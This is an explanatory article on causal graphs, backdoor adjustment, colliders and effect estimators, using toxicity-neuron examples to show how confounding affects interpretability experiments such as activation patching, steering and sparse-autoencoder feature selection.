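# Causal graphs and backdoor adjustment for interventions on language model activations

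## What is a causal graph, and what does it mean to intervene on a language model's activations?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen if somebody changed something, as opposed to which things tend to occur together. Its methods were developed in genetics, economics and epidemiology, and in recent years researchers who study the inner workings of language models have borrowed them to answer similar questions. A language model turns a prompt into an output through a long series of intermediate vectors of numbers, called activations, one for each component of the model at each position in the text. A researcher may notice that a certain activation is large whenever the model writes something rude, and want to know whether that activation causes the rudeness. It may, or the prompts that lead to rude replies may mostly be about politics, and the activation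 may be large for anything about politics.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from variable X to variable Y means that X directly influences Y. The arrows never form a cycle, so no variable can cause itself. The variables with an arrow into Y are called Y's parents.

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the 1920s, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains why Wright needed diagrams as well as equations. Suppose the severity of a symptom, y, depends on the severity of a disease, x, and on other factors, u, so that y = βx + u. Rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom causes the disease. An arrow from disease to symptom, with none coming back, shows that the disease affects the symptom and not the reverse. Pearl adds that drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, of whatever size, while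 leaving one out assumes that the influence is zero, so the strong assumptions in a causal graph are in its missing arrows.

A structural causal model adds functions to the causal graph. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as a set of background variables with values set outside the model, the variables the model is meant to explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from the variable's parents and some of the background variables. All the randomness (the "noise") is in the background variables, so their values determine the values of all the explained variables.

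In their worked example, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant people nearly always have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to people with high blood pressure and rarely to anyone else. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the rest survive.

The drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. If a health official made everybody take it, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. Yet in the records, 74% of the people who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. The 74% is the share of resistant people among those who took the drug, because only resistant people survive taking it. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which makes the two correlate whatever effect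 the treatment has.

In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability of survival among people observed to take the drug, which is 0.74, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability of survival if everyone were made to take it, which is 0.25. In a structural causal model, do(X = x) means replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. Blood pressure then no longer affects who gets the drug, so taking the drug no longer gives any information about resistance. A randomised trial does the same thing physically by assigning treatment by coin flip.

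Before the cut, a path ran from the drug back to blood pressure, back again to resistance, and then forward to survival. Pearl calls any path that begins with an arrow *into* the treatment a backdoor path. When nobody can run the trial, the usual remedy is to measure something on the path and compare patients with the same value of it. "Backdoor" has an unrelated meaning in AI security, where it refers to a hidden trigger that somebody has planted in a model, such as a phrase that switches on bad behaviour.

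The same table of patients and deaths is compatible with a drug that helps and a drug that harms, so the data alone can't show which is true, and someone has to supply the causal graph. Pearl writes that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on a causal assumption that those data cannot test. In most fields, scientists can't learn the exact functions that determine each variable from its causes, so Bareinboim and colleagues develop the rest of their theory for a scientist who has at best partial knowledge of them.

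### The forward pass as a causal graph

A neural network is the unusual case in which the functions are a computer program that the researcher has on disk. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts from a network with two hidden layers:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The graph is X → H₁ → H₂ → Y. The input X is drawn at random from a collection of inputs, and nothing else in the system is random. The input and the intervention together determine the hidden activations H₁ and H₂ and the output Y.

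A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has many more arrows but is no different in kind. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one out as a structural causal model, using a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. The model cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector. Then, at token position t, layer l computes:

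aₜˡ = Attn(z₁ˡ⁻¹, …, zₜˡ⁻¹)
mₜˡ = MLP(zₜˡ⁻¹)
zₜˡ = zₜˡ⁻¹ + aₜˡ + mₜˡ

Attn is attention, which combines information from the current position and earlier ones. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum z is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model rescales z and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. One computation from prompt to logits is called a forward pass.

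The arrows follow from the equations. Each z is a parent of the next layer's attention output, of its MLP output and of the next z. No arrow runs from a later position in the text to an earlier one, because attention only looks backwards. And since the residual stream is a sum, what a component adds in layer 3 can travel straight to the end at its own position, as well as through any of the layers in between. (The equations let the MLP read zˡ⁻¹, though McGrath and colleagues mention further on that the MLP comes after attention in their model. That order puts one more arrow in the graph, from aˡ to mˡ.)

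The prompt is a common cause of every activation and of the output, as resistance was a common cause in the drug example. It corresponds to the background variables, and the distribution of prompts corresponds to the noise. If the outcome is sampled text instead of logits, the random draw of each token adds more noise. An activation in layer 10 and the tone of the reply can be correlated just because both depend on what the user asked. The activation may also be a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from the prompt to the reply. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses "mediator" for any neuron or attention head that researchers study by intervening on it. A single activation can therefore transmit part of the prompt's influence and correlate with another part that it does not transmit.

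To intervene, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen component, replaces the vector it has just computed with another, and lets the remaining layers run. McGrath and colleagues write this with Pearl's do-operator as do(Aₜˡ = ã), where ã is the substitute vector. The effect on a given prompt is the logit with the intervention minus the logit without it.

McGrath and colleagues describe the conditions for causal analysis of language models as almost the reverse of the usual ones, because the researcher knows the causal model "with complete certainty", can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, draw the same contrast with weather, brains and economies. The difference is greatest for questions about single cases, such as whether patients who went without a drug and died would have lived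 if they had taken it. In the invented model of Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of them would have, a figure they can compute only because they wrote the model's functions. No experiment could find it, since nobody can go back and treat patients who have died. For a language model, a researcher can answer the matching question by running one more forward pass on the same prompt with the intervention applied.

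However, the graph that the researcher knows completely is a graph of vectors. McGrath and colleagues concede that the parameters have no obvious meaning and that nobody has settled how to group them into sensible units. They worked with whole layers, which they thought were probably too coarse. Geiger and colleagues say of deep learning in general that we already have, in one sense, all the low-level causal facts, but that these facts don't amount to understanding. Concepts such as "politics" and "rudeness" are not nodes in the known graph. To study them, the researcher has to draw them in by judgement, much as an epidemiologist would, and can't be as certain about their arrows as about the rest of the graph.

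### Tools that read activations and tools that change them

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, separates methods that observe activations from causal tests, which manipulate them to find out how the behaviour changes. Observing activations is like reading patient records in the drug example.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from an activation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. McGrath and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. If the probe predicts well, the activation carries information about the property. But a probe only observes activations and doesn't change the forward pass, so it can't show whether later layers use that information.

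Researchers also use sparse autoencoders first to observe activations. Single neurons tend to be active for several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a long list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild h approximately as a sum of fixed directions weighted by those numbers. Each entry in the list is a feature. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. This is still observation, so they can make the same mistake as in the example where apparent rudeness was really politics. They intervene when they change a feature's value and put the altered vector back into the model.

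Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher overwrites a component's output, either with zeros or with the component's output on another prompt. The second variant is called resample ablation. McGrath and colleagues used it on prompts that call for a fact, such as a named athlete's sport. They replaced a layer's output with its values from 15 other prompts in the dataset and recorded the change in the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest. They used that many prompts because the results varied widely from one replacement to another.

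Activation patching also overwrites an activation, but the researcher picks the substitute for what it contains. The usual design has two prompts. The clean one might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted one has Mary giving the drink, so that the answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the activation of interest, then runs the corrupted prompt with the stored activation copied in at the same place. The score g is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and Asiaee gives the usual measure of recovery:

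Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. With invented numbers, if g is 3 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 1.5 on the patched run, then Δ is 4.5/6, or 0.75, and the patch has restored three quarters of the clean behaviour. Studies report an average of Δ over many prompt pairs. Asiaee's advice is to state which population of prompts and which rule for choosing components the average refers to, since these are part of the estimand, the exact quantity that the study sets out to measure.

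Ablation and patching are both what Geiger and colleagues call hard interventions: a constant replaces the component's function, as in do(X = x). They also define soft interventions, which replace the function with another function that may still depend on the parents. Steering belongs there. The researcher takes an activation h, usually from the residual stream, and adds a fixed direction to it:

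h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The model still computes h from the prompt, so the arrows into the activation stay in place and its value shifts by αv. For any one prompt, this is equivalent to do(H = h + αv), but the imposed value depends on the prompt.

Steering a model by adding a vector v to its activations is an intervention, but v usually comes from observation. In the most common method, difference of means, the researcher collects texts with a concept and texts without it, averages the activations over each collection, and subtracts the second average from the first. Any other difference between the two collections also goes into v. If the rude examples are mostly about politics and the polite ones are not, adding v to make a model ruder also adds a component for politics.

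## What is a backdoor path, and how does adjustment block it?

Researchers can misjudge the effect of a single neuron as easily as that of a steering vector. In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, half are about politics and half are about cooking. One neuron fires on 80% of the politics prompts and 20% of the cooking prompts. The model's replies are toxic on 20% of the politics prompts and 5% of the cooking prompts, whether or not the neuron fires.

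| Topic | Neuron | Prompts | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | fires | 400 | 80 |
| Politics | silent | 100 | 20 |
| Cooking | fires | 100 | 5 |
| Cooking | silent | 400 | 20 |

If we ignore the topic, we count 85 toxic replies among the 500 prompts on which the neuron fires (17%) and 40 among the 500 on which it is silent (8%). The neuron seems to double the rate of toxic replies, though it has no effect on that rate.

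The causal graph is neuron ← topic → toxicity, which is a single backdoor path. With three variables, the researcher should obviously compare prompts on the same topic. In a larger graph, it is often unclear which variables to hold fixed, and some natural choices make the estimate worse. Choosing well requires rules for when a path creates a correlation and when conditioning removes it.

### Chains, forks and colliders

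*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) counts any sequence of arrows as a path, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, or including it in a regression, which has a similar purpose. How conditioning on a variable affects a path depends on how the arrows meet at that variable. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) goes through the possible arrangements.

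In a chain, X → Z → Y, the variable Z is a mediator. For example, a neuron in an early layer might excite a neuron in a later layer, which makes a rude word more likely. The early neuron's activation and the rude word are then correlated, but they are independent among prompts on which the later neuron has the same value, so conditioning on Z blocks the path.

In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the variable Z is a common cause of X and Y, like the topic in the example. X and Y correlate until the researcher conditions on Z.

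A collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves the opposite way. X and Y start out independent, and conditioning on their common effect Z makes them correlate. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) repeats a well-known example in which talent and beauty both lead to Hollywood celebrity. Even if the two are unrelated in the whole population, a celebrity without much talent is probably beautiful, so talent and beauty are negatively correlated among celebrities. Pearl's 2009 survey uses two fair coins that don't influence each other. If a witness says that at least one coin is tails, the chance that the second coin is tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if the first coin then turns out to be heads, it rises to 1. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the usual medical case, in which two unrelated diseases are each enough to put someone in hospital.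 Among hospital patients, having one makes the other less likely.

Conditioning on an effect of a variable partly conditions on the variable itself. For example, someone who studies only people on magazine covers has partly conditioned on celebrity, and will find some of the same false correlation between talent and beauty.

Put together, a set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

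- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects, direct or indirect, is in Z.

Blocking a path at one point blocks the whole path. A path that contains a collider therefore needs no adjustment, as long as the researcher does not adjust for the collider or any of its effects.

### The backdoor criterion

Pearl developed his test for a good adjustment set in the early 1990s and stated it in full in his 1995 paper, which opens with an example about oat fields. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured and which also predicts this year's. The investigator therefore can't randomise, and wants to know which soil measurements to adjust for instead.

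A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, meaning an effect of X, direct or indirect, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

Once condition 2 is met, any remaining correlation between X and Y must come through paths that start with an arrow out of X, which include every path by which X affects Y. Under condition 1, the researcher does not interfere with these paths.

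In the drug example from the previous section, the backdoor path was drug ← blood pressure ← resistance → survival. Blood pressure is the middle of a chain on this path and resistance is the middle of a fork, so conditioning on either one blocks the path. A doctor who can't test for resistance can adjust for blood pressure instead. Blood pressure isn't a common cause of treatment and survival, but a variable in an adjustment set doesn't have to be a confounder.

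The parents of X always satisfy the criterion if the researcher can measure all of them. Often some are out of reach, which is why it helps that other sets can work. But a variable can be necessary and still not be enough. Pearl's 2009 survey has a graph in which Z₃ is a common cause of X and Y, so that every valid adjustment set must include it. Z₃ is also a collider on another path:

X ← W₁ ← Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂ → W₂ → Y

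That path is blocked until the researcher conditions on Z₃, which they must do. Also conditioning on any one of the other four variables on the path blocks it again.

Cinelli and colleagues point out that free software will find the valid adjustment sets once someone has drawn the graph. The software can't check whether the graph is right.

### Where the adjustment formula comes from

If Z satisfies the criterion, the effect of setting X to x is

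P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

Backdoor adjustment takes the probability of the outcome among cases with X = x at each value of Z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value of Z is. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive it for the simplest graph, in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y.

Write Pₘ for probabilities in the modified graph, where do(x) has removed the arrow from Z to X. By definition, P(y | do(x)) is Pₘ(y | x). Splitting this by the value of Z gives

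Pₘ(y | x) = Σz Pₘ(y | x, z) Pₘ(z | x)

In the modified graph, the only path between Z and X runs through the collider Y, so X and Z are independent and Pₘ(z | x) = Pₘ(z). Pₘ(z) equals P(z), because removing an arrow *out of* Z doesn't change how Z is generated. Pₘ(y | x, z) equals P(y | x, z), because Y depends on X and Z in the same way however X got its value. Substituting these gives the formula, whose right-hand side contains only quantities that come from ordinary observation.

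The criterion's two conditions serve the same purposes in larger graphs. If Z contains no effects of X, then setting X does not change the distribution of Z. If Z blocks every backdoor path, then among cases with the same z, Y has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set X = x.

The naive estimate also splits by the value of Z:

P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The only difference is in the last factor, which is where confounding enters. The naive estimate weights each value of Z by how common it is *among cases with X = x*, when the correct weight is how common it is overall.

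For the neuron, with topic as Z, the naive calculation is

- fires: 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.17
- silent: 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08

and the adjusted calculation is

- fires: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125
- silent: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125

Both are 12.5%, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. The original gap between 17% and 8% came from two differences. Politics prompts are 15 percentage points more toxic than cooking prompts, and they make up 80% of the prompts on which the neuron fires but 20% of the others, a difference of 60 points. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.6 gives 0.09, which is the whole gap. If either difference were zero, there would be no confounding.

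Adjustment can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example with 700 patients, in which 93% of the men who took a drug recovered, against 87% of the men who didn't. For women, the figures were 73% and 69%. But most of those who took the drug were women, who recovered less often than men with or without it, so in the combined data about 78% of patients who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who didn't. Adjusting for gender gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

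The adjusted result depends on P(z), the mix of topics in the prompts. If 90% of the prompts were about cooking, the adjusted rate of toxicity would be 6.5% with or without the neuron. If a neuron had a real effect that differed between topics, the size of its average effect would also depend on the mix.

### The three assumptions

Drawing a causal conclusion from the table takes three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins (2024) call "often heroic" in their epidemiology textbook, *Causal Inference*. Their example uses records of 20 heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died, and of the 7 who didn't, 3 died. Among patients in critical condition, two thirds died with or without a transplant, and among the others a quarter did, so adjusting for condition gives no effect. If doctors had assigned the hearts by lottery, with better odds for critical patients, the design of the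 experiment would justify this conclusion. If the same records came from a hospital archive, the conclusion would be justified only if the assumptions held.

**No unmeasured confounding** means that, among cases with the same value of Z, nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is also called exchangeability or ignorability, and the backdoor criterion is a way of checking it on a graph. In the example, it would fail if the neuron responded mainly to *angry* political prompts and angry prompts also drew more toxic replies. Adjusting for topic would then leave part of the confounding in place, and the table above would not show this. When a researcher knows of a confounder but can't measure it, other methods sometimes work, such as Pearl's front-door adjustment, which relies on a mediator.

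**Overlap.** Every value of the treatment must be possible at every value of Z. If the neuron never fired on a cooking prompt, the toxicity rate for cooking prompts on which it fires would be 0/0, so the formula would be undefined. The researcher can at least check this assumption by counting the cases in each cell. It is a particular problem for neural networks because the prompt fixes every activation.

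**Consistency** requires each treatment value to correspond to a well-defined intervention, the same one that occurred in the data. "The neuron fires" may not meet this requirement, because it may cover activations of 0.2 and of 9, which have different effects on the reply. Until the researcher specifies how strongly the neuron is to fire, P(toxic | do(fires)) has no single meaning, and an estimate from prompts on which it fired weakly may be useless for predicting what happens when someone sets it to 9.

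### Four ways to compute the estimate

The adjustment formula defines a quantity, and there are several ways to estimate it from a finite sample. These methods give similar estimates when every cell has plenty of data, but their errors differ when some cells have too little.

Stratification applies the formula literally, as in the calculation above. The researcher splits the data by the value of Z, works out the outcome rate for each treatment in each part, and averages. This makes no assumption about the shape of any relationship, but it works poorly when Z has many possible values. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a prompt make more than a million combinations, and nearly all of them will contain one prompt or none.

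Outcome regression fits a model m(x, z) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the adjustment set. The researcher uses it to predict toxicity for every prompt as if the neuron had fired, and again as if it had been silent, and compares the two averages. With a linear model, the difference is the coefficient on the neuron. In the example, that coefficient is 0.09 when toxicity is regressed on the neuron alone and 0 when topic is included. Cinelli and colleagues warn that when the true relationship isn't linear, the coefficient need not equal the average effect, and the researcher has to average predictions instead.

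Regression can handle many variables because it uses data from some cells to make predictions for others, but this can also make its estimates unreliable. If the neuron almost never fires on cooking prompts, the regression will still predict what happens when it does, by extrapolating from politics prompts. The prediction may look precise but depend mostly on the type of curve the researcher chose, so a linear and a quadratic model may fit the data equally well and give quite different effects.

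Inverse propensity weighting models the treatment instead of the outcome. The propensity score is P(x | z), the probability of receiving the treatment given the adjustment set. Multiplying and dividing the terms of the adjustment formula by it gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

so each case counts in proportion to one over the probability of the treatment it got. A politics prompt on which the neuron fires has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a cooking prompt on which it fires has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 80 toxic replies in the first group then count as 100, and the 5 in the second count as 25. That makes 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5% again. Hernán and Robins describe the result as a pseudo-population, in which every individual appears once with the treatment and once without, so that the treatment no longer depends on Z. They also prove that, given overlap, weighting and stratification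 are mathematically equivalent.

The method is unstable when a propensity score is close to zero. Suppose the neuron fired on only 1% of the 500 cooking prompts, which is five prompts, each with a weight of 100. Cooking prompts should contribute 2.5 percentage points to the estimate of 12.5%. But about three times in four, none of the five replies will be toxic, and cooking prompts will contribute nothing. If exactly one is toxic, they will contribute 10 points. Stratification has the same problem, since one toxic reply out of five gives a rate of 20% for half of all prompts. With weighting, the problem is at least easy to spot, because the researcher can look for large weights.

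Activations are also continuous, so the probability that a neuron's output is exactly 3.7162 is zero. Hernán and Robins show that the simple weighting formula is biased for continuous treatments even with no unmeasured confounding. The researcher must either use a generalised version of the formula or split the activation into "fires" and "silent", which again raises doubt about consistency.

Doubly robust estimation combines an outcome model with a propensity model. For "fires", it computes this for each prompt and averages over all of them:

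m(1, z) + (F / e(z)) × (Y − m(1, z))

Here F is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if not, Y is 1 if the reply was toxic, m(1, z) is the predicted toxicity when the neuron fires, and e(z) is the propensity score. The first term is the outcome regression, and the second corrects it using the regression's weighted errors on prompts where the neuron fired.

The estimate is right in large samples if either model is right. Suppose in the example that the propensity scores are correct but the outcome model ignores topic and predicts 17% for every prompt on which the neuron fires. On politics it predicts 68 toxic replies among 400 and there are 80, an error of 12, which becomes 15 after weighting by 1.25. On cooking it predicts 17 among 100 and there are 5, an error of −12, which becomes −60 after weighting by 5. The total of −45 over 1,000 prompts is a correction of −4.5 points, which brings 17% down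 to 12.5%. Now suppose that the outcome model is correct but the propensity model gives a score of 0.5 for everything. The errors within each topic add up to zero, so they still add up to zero after weighting, and the estimate is the average prediction, 12.5%.

The estimator has no such protection when both models are wrong. It still divides by e(z), so a propensity score near zero can make its estimates unstable, much like those from plain weighting, unless the outcome model's errors are small.

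None of these four methods can make up for a bad choice of Z. They all estimate the right-hand side of the adjustment formula, which isn't generally the causal effect if Z fails the backdoor criterion. In his 2009 survey, Pearl stresses this about propensity scores in particular, which some statisticians had cited as a reason to adjust for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible.

### Variables that should stay out

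An old rule of thumb defines a confounder as any variable that correlates with both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl objects that a mediator also correlates with both. Economists and social scientists call a variable a "bad control" if adding it distorts the estimate.

Here is the chain from earlier with invented numbers. An early neuron fires on half of all prompts, independently of anything else about them. A later neuron fires 90% of the time when the early neuron fires and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The reply is toxic 30% of the time when the later neuron fires, and never when it doesn't. The toxicity rate is therefore 27% when the early neuron fires and 3% when it doesn't, an effect of 24 percentage points. A researcher who adjusts for the later neuron will find the same toxicity rate whether or not the early neuron fires, 30% when the later neuron fires and 0% when it doesn't,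 and will conclude that the early neuron does nothing. The adjusted comparison correctly shows that the early neuron has no effect that *bypasses* the later one, but it misses the effect that passes through it.

This mistake is less obvious when a researcher labels topics from the model's replies instead of the prompts. If the neuron sometimes leads the model to bring politics into an answer about cooking, the topic of the reply is an effect of the neuron, and adjusting for it removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

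We can't detect the mistake from the data. In the drug example of the previous section, blood pressure affected who got the drug, so adjusting for it was right. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a drug study in which researchers measured blood pressure at the end, after the drug had changed it. The graph is the same except that the arrow between drug and blood pressure points the other way. Even if the numbers are the same in both studies, adjusting is wrong in the second, and the unadjusted table gives the effect.

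Conditioning on a collider can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose that a neuron fires on 500 of 1,000 prompts, and that 10% of replies are toxic whether it fires or not. To get a smaller dataset with plenty of interesting cases, a researcher keeps only the 550 prompts on which the neuron fired or the reply was toxic. Of the 500 prompts on which the neuron fired, 50 (10%) have toxic replies. The other 50 were included only because their replies were toxic, so their rate is 100%. In this dataset, the neuron seems to reduce the toxicity rate from 100% to 10%. Inclusion in the dataset is the collider, because it depends on both the neuron and the reply. The researcher conditioned on it by selecting the data, without adding anything to a regression. Econometricians call this sample selection bias, according to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024).

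A collider may also have confused epidemiologists for years. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship is reversed. Cinelli and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which are more dangerous. If a small baby's mother doesn't smoke, something else made the baby small, often one of these more dangerous conditions. Comparing only small babies therefore makes smoking look protective.

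Both of these colliders are effects of the treatment, so condition 1 of the criterion rules them out. It would be convenient if every variable fixed *before* the treatment were safe, and several standard textbooks have more or less said so. The counterexample is the graph

X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

in which Z comes before X and correlates with both X and Y. Here the unadjusted estimate is correct and adjusting for Z spoils it. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate it with a study of whether civic engagement spreads between friends. Whether two people are friends depends on the character of each, and so does how engaged each of them is. If the study includes only pairs of friends, their engagement can correlate even if neither has ever influenced the other.

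How much this matters in practice was still an open question according to *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016). Cinelli and colleagues' formulas for linear models suggest that the error is usually small. If every arrow has a standardised strength of 0.5, adjusting for Z in the graph above causes an error of about 0.07, whereas leaving out an ordinary common cause with arrows of the same strength causes an error of 0.25. The first error is smaller because it involves a product of four strengths rather than two. So adjusting is often the smaller risk when a researcher suspects that a variable is a confounder but worries that it may also be a collider. But that judgement depends on arrow strengths that nobody has measured, and if Z is both, you can't tell from the graph alone whether adjusting helps.

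Adjusting for a variable that affects X, and affects Y only through X, closes no backdoor path. It also removes some of the variation in X used to estimate its effect on Y, so the estimate is less precise. If there is an unmeasured confounder, the adjustment increases the remaining bias. In linear models the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ²), where λ is the standardised strength of the arrow from the variable into X. When λ is 0.8 the bias is nearly three times as large, and when it is 0.95 about ten times. Activations in the layer just below a neuron can predict its activation very well. If some of them affect the output only through that neuron, adjusting for them will increase the bias from any unmeasured confounder.

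## If the experimenter sets the activation, what is left to be confounded?

The neuron that seemed to double the rate of toxic replies had a backdoor path because the prompt determined when it fired. When a researcher overwrites the neuron's output, the prompt no longer determines it. Overwriting is a do-operation, and *Causal-LLaVA* (2025), which is about models that describe objects missing from an image, states the usual conclusion that cutting the arrow from the confounder Z to X blocks the backdoor path X ← Z → Y. This would mean that anyone who can intervene doesn't need adjustment sets.

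The argument is correct for one estimand, which is the average effect of that exact edit on the output over the prompts the researcher tested. Write Y(p) for the output on prompt p in an ordinary run and Yₑ(p) for the output on the same prompt with the edit. Over n prompts the estimand is

(1/n) Σₚ [Yₑ(p) − Y(p)]

and the researcher can compute both terms for every prompt. The edited runs and the ordinary runs have the same mix of topics, lengths and difficulty because they have the same prompts. The three assumptions from the previous section give no trouble here. Nothing influences which prompts get the edit, since they all do, every prompt also gets an ordinary run, and the edit is an exact instruction in code. The argument even covers steering, which leaves the arrows into the activation in place. The treatment is then the switch that turns steering on, and no arrow points at the switch.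 If the model samples its replies, the researcher needs several per prompt, but that only adds noise.

Researchers rarely want to know only the effect of an edit. They also want to say that a certain layer determines whether the model refuses, or that a certain vector represents honesty. These claims can be confounded. The estimated effect can be confounded too, if the researcher chooses whether to apply the edit based on the prompt.

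### Three rungs and a refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who study the inside of language models should state which causal question they are asking and check whether their evidence can answer it. They sort the questions by the three rungs of Pearl's hierarchy and hold that evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses some requests.

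| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change the refusal rate? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will survive new jailbreaks |
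| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this forward pass | The same holds for other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that somebody has written to get round a model's refusals.

Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching reaches only the interventional rung of Pearl's causal ladder, because a counterfactual needs a structural causal model that fixes what stays the same between the real run and the imagined one. This seems too strict for questions about activation vectors, since the language model's program is a structural causal model and the researcher can rerun it on the same prompt. The objection does apply to questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Recognising harm isn't a variable in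 the program, so someone first has to specify which activations count as recognising it.

Asking a question on the right rung doesn't guarantee an answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore separate the estimand from its identifiability. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out its other possible values. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. A claim about a model can go wrong because the evidence is on too low a rung, or because evidence on the right rung still fits several answers.

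Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared each method's rung on the causal ladder with the rung that the wording suggests. About 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. A typical case is a patching result that the paper describes as "the circuit". The figure is rough because language models did the labelling, people checked only 43 of the claims, and agreement between the models was moderate (0.56 for the rung of the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The scheme also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word loosely. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. They warn against taking either number as a sign that the findings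 are wrong.

### Choosing where to intervene

Before anyone can edit an activation, somebody has to pick one, and models have far too many to try them all with care. The usual shortcut is to record activations on many texts and choose the neuron, feature or direction that best separates the texts with some behaviour from the texts without it. Confounding can affect that choice in the ordinary way:

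activation ← topic → behaviour

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied what this shortcut selects. Other researchers had found "reasoning features" by comparing feature activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions are also full of words like "wait" and "let", so a feature may respond only to the words:

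feature ← telltale words ← kind of text → reasoning

Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly, then inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. This intervenes on the words while keeping the text free of reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became noticeably more active.

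For the remaining features, a language model guessed what each one detected, wrote text that should activate it without containing any reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 features tested this way was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since a feature had to stay active under any rewording that kept the logic. The language model also made the final judgement. The result therefore does not rule out features that respond to both reasoning and its usual vocabulary, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

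Sparse autoencoders may be especially prone to this. In a simplified model, Ma and colleagues treat a word such as "wait" as a single direction that is the same in every text, while the rest of the reasoning is spread over many directions that vary from text to text. The training objective penalizes every active feature, which favors keeping the one stable direction and dropping most of the others. They present this model as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof about real autoencoders.

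Directions from classifiers have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on properties that correlate with the concept but aren't needed for it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that an analysis can also flag a concept the model never used if that concept correlates with one the model did use.

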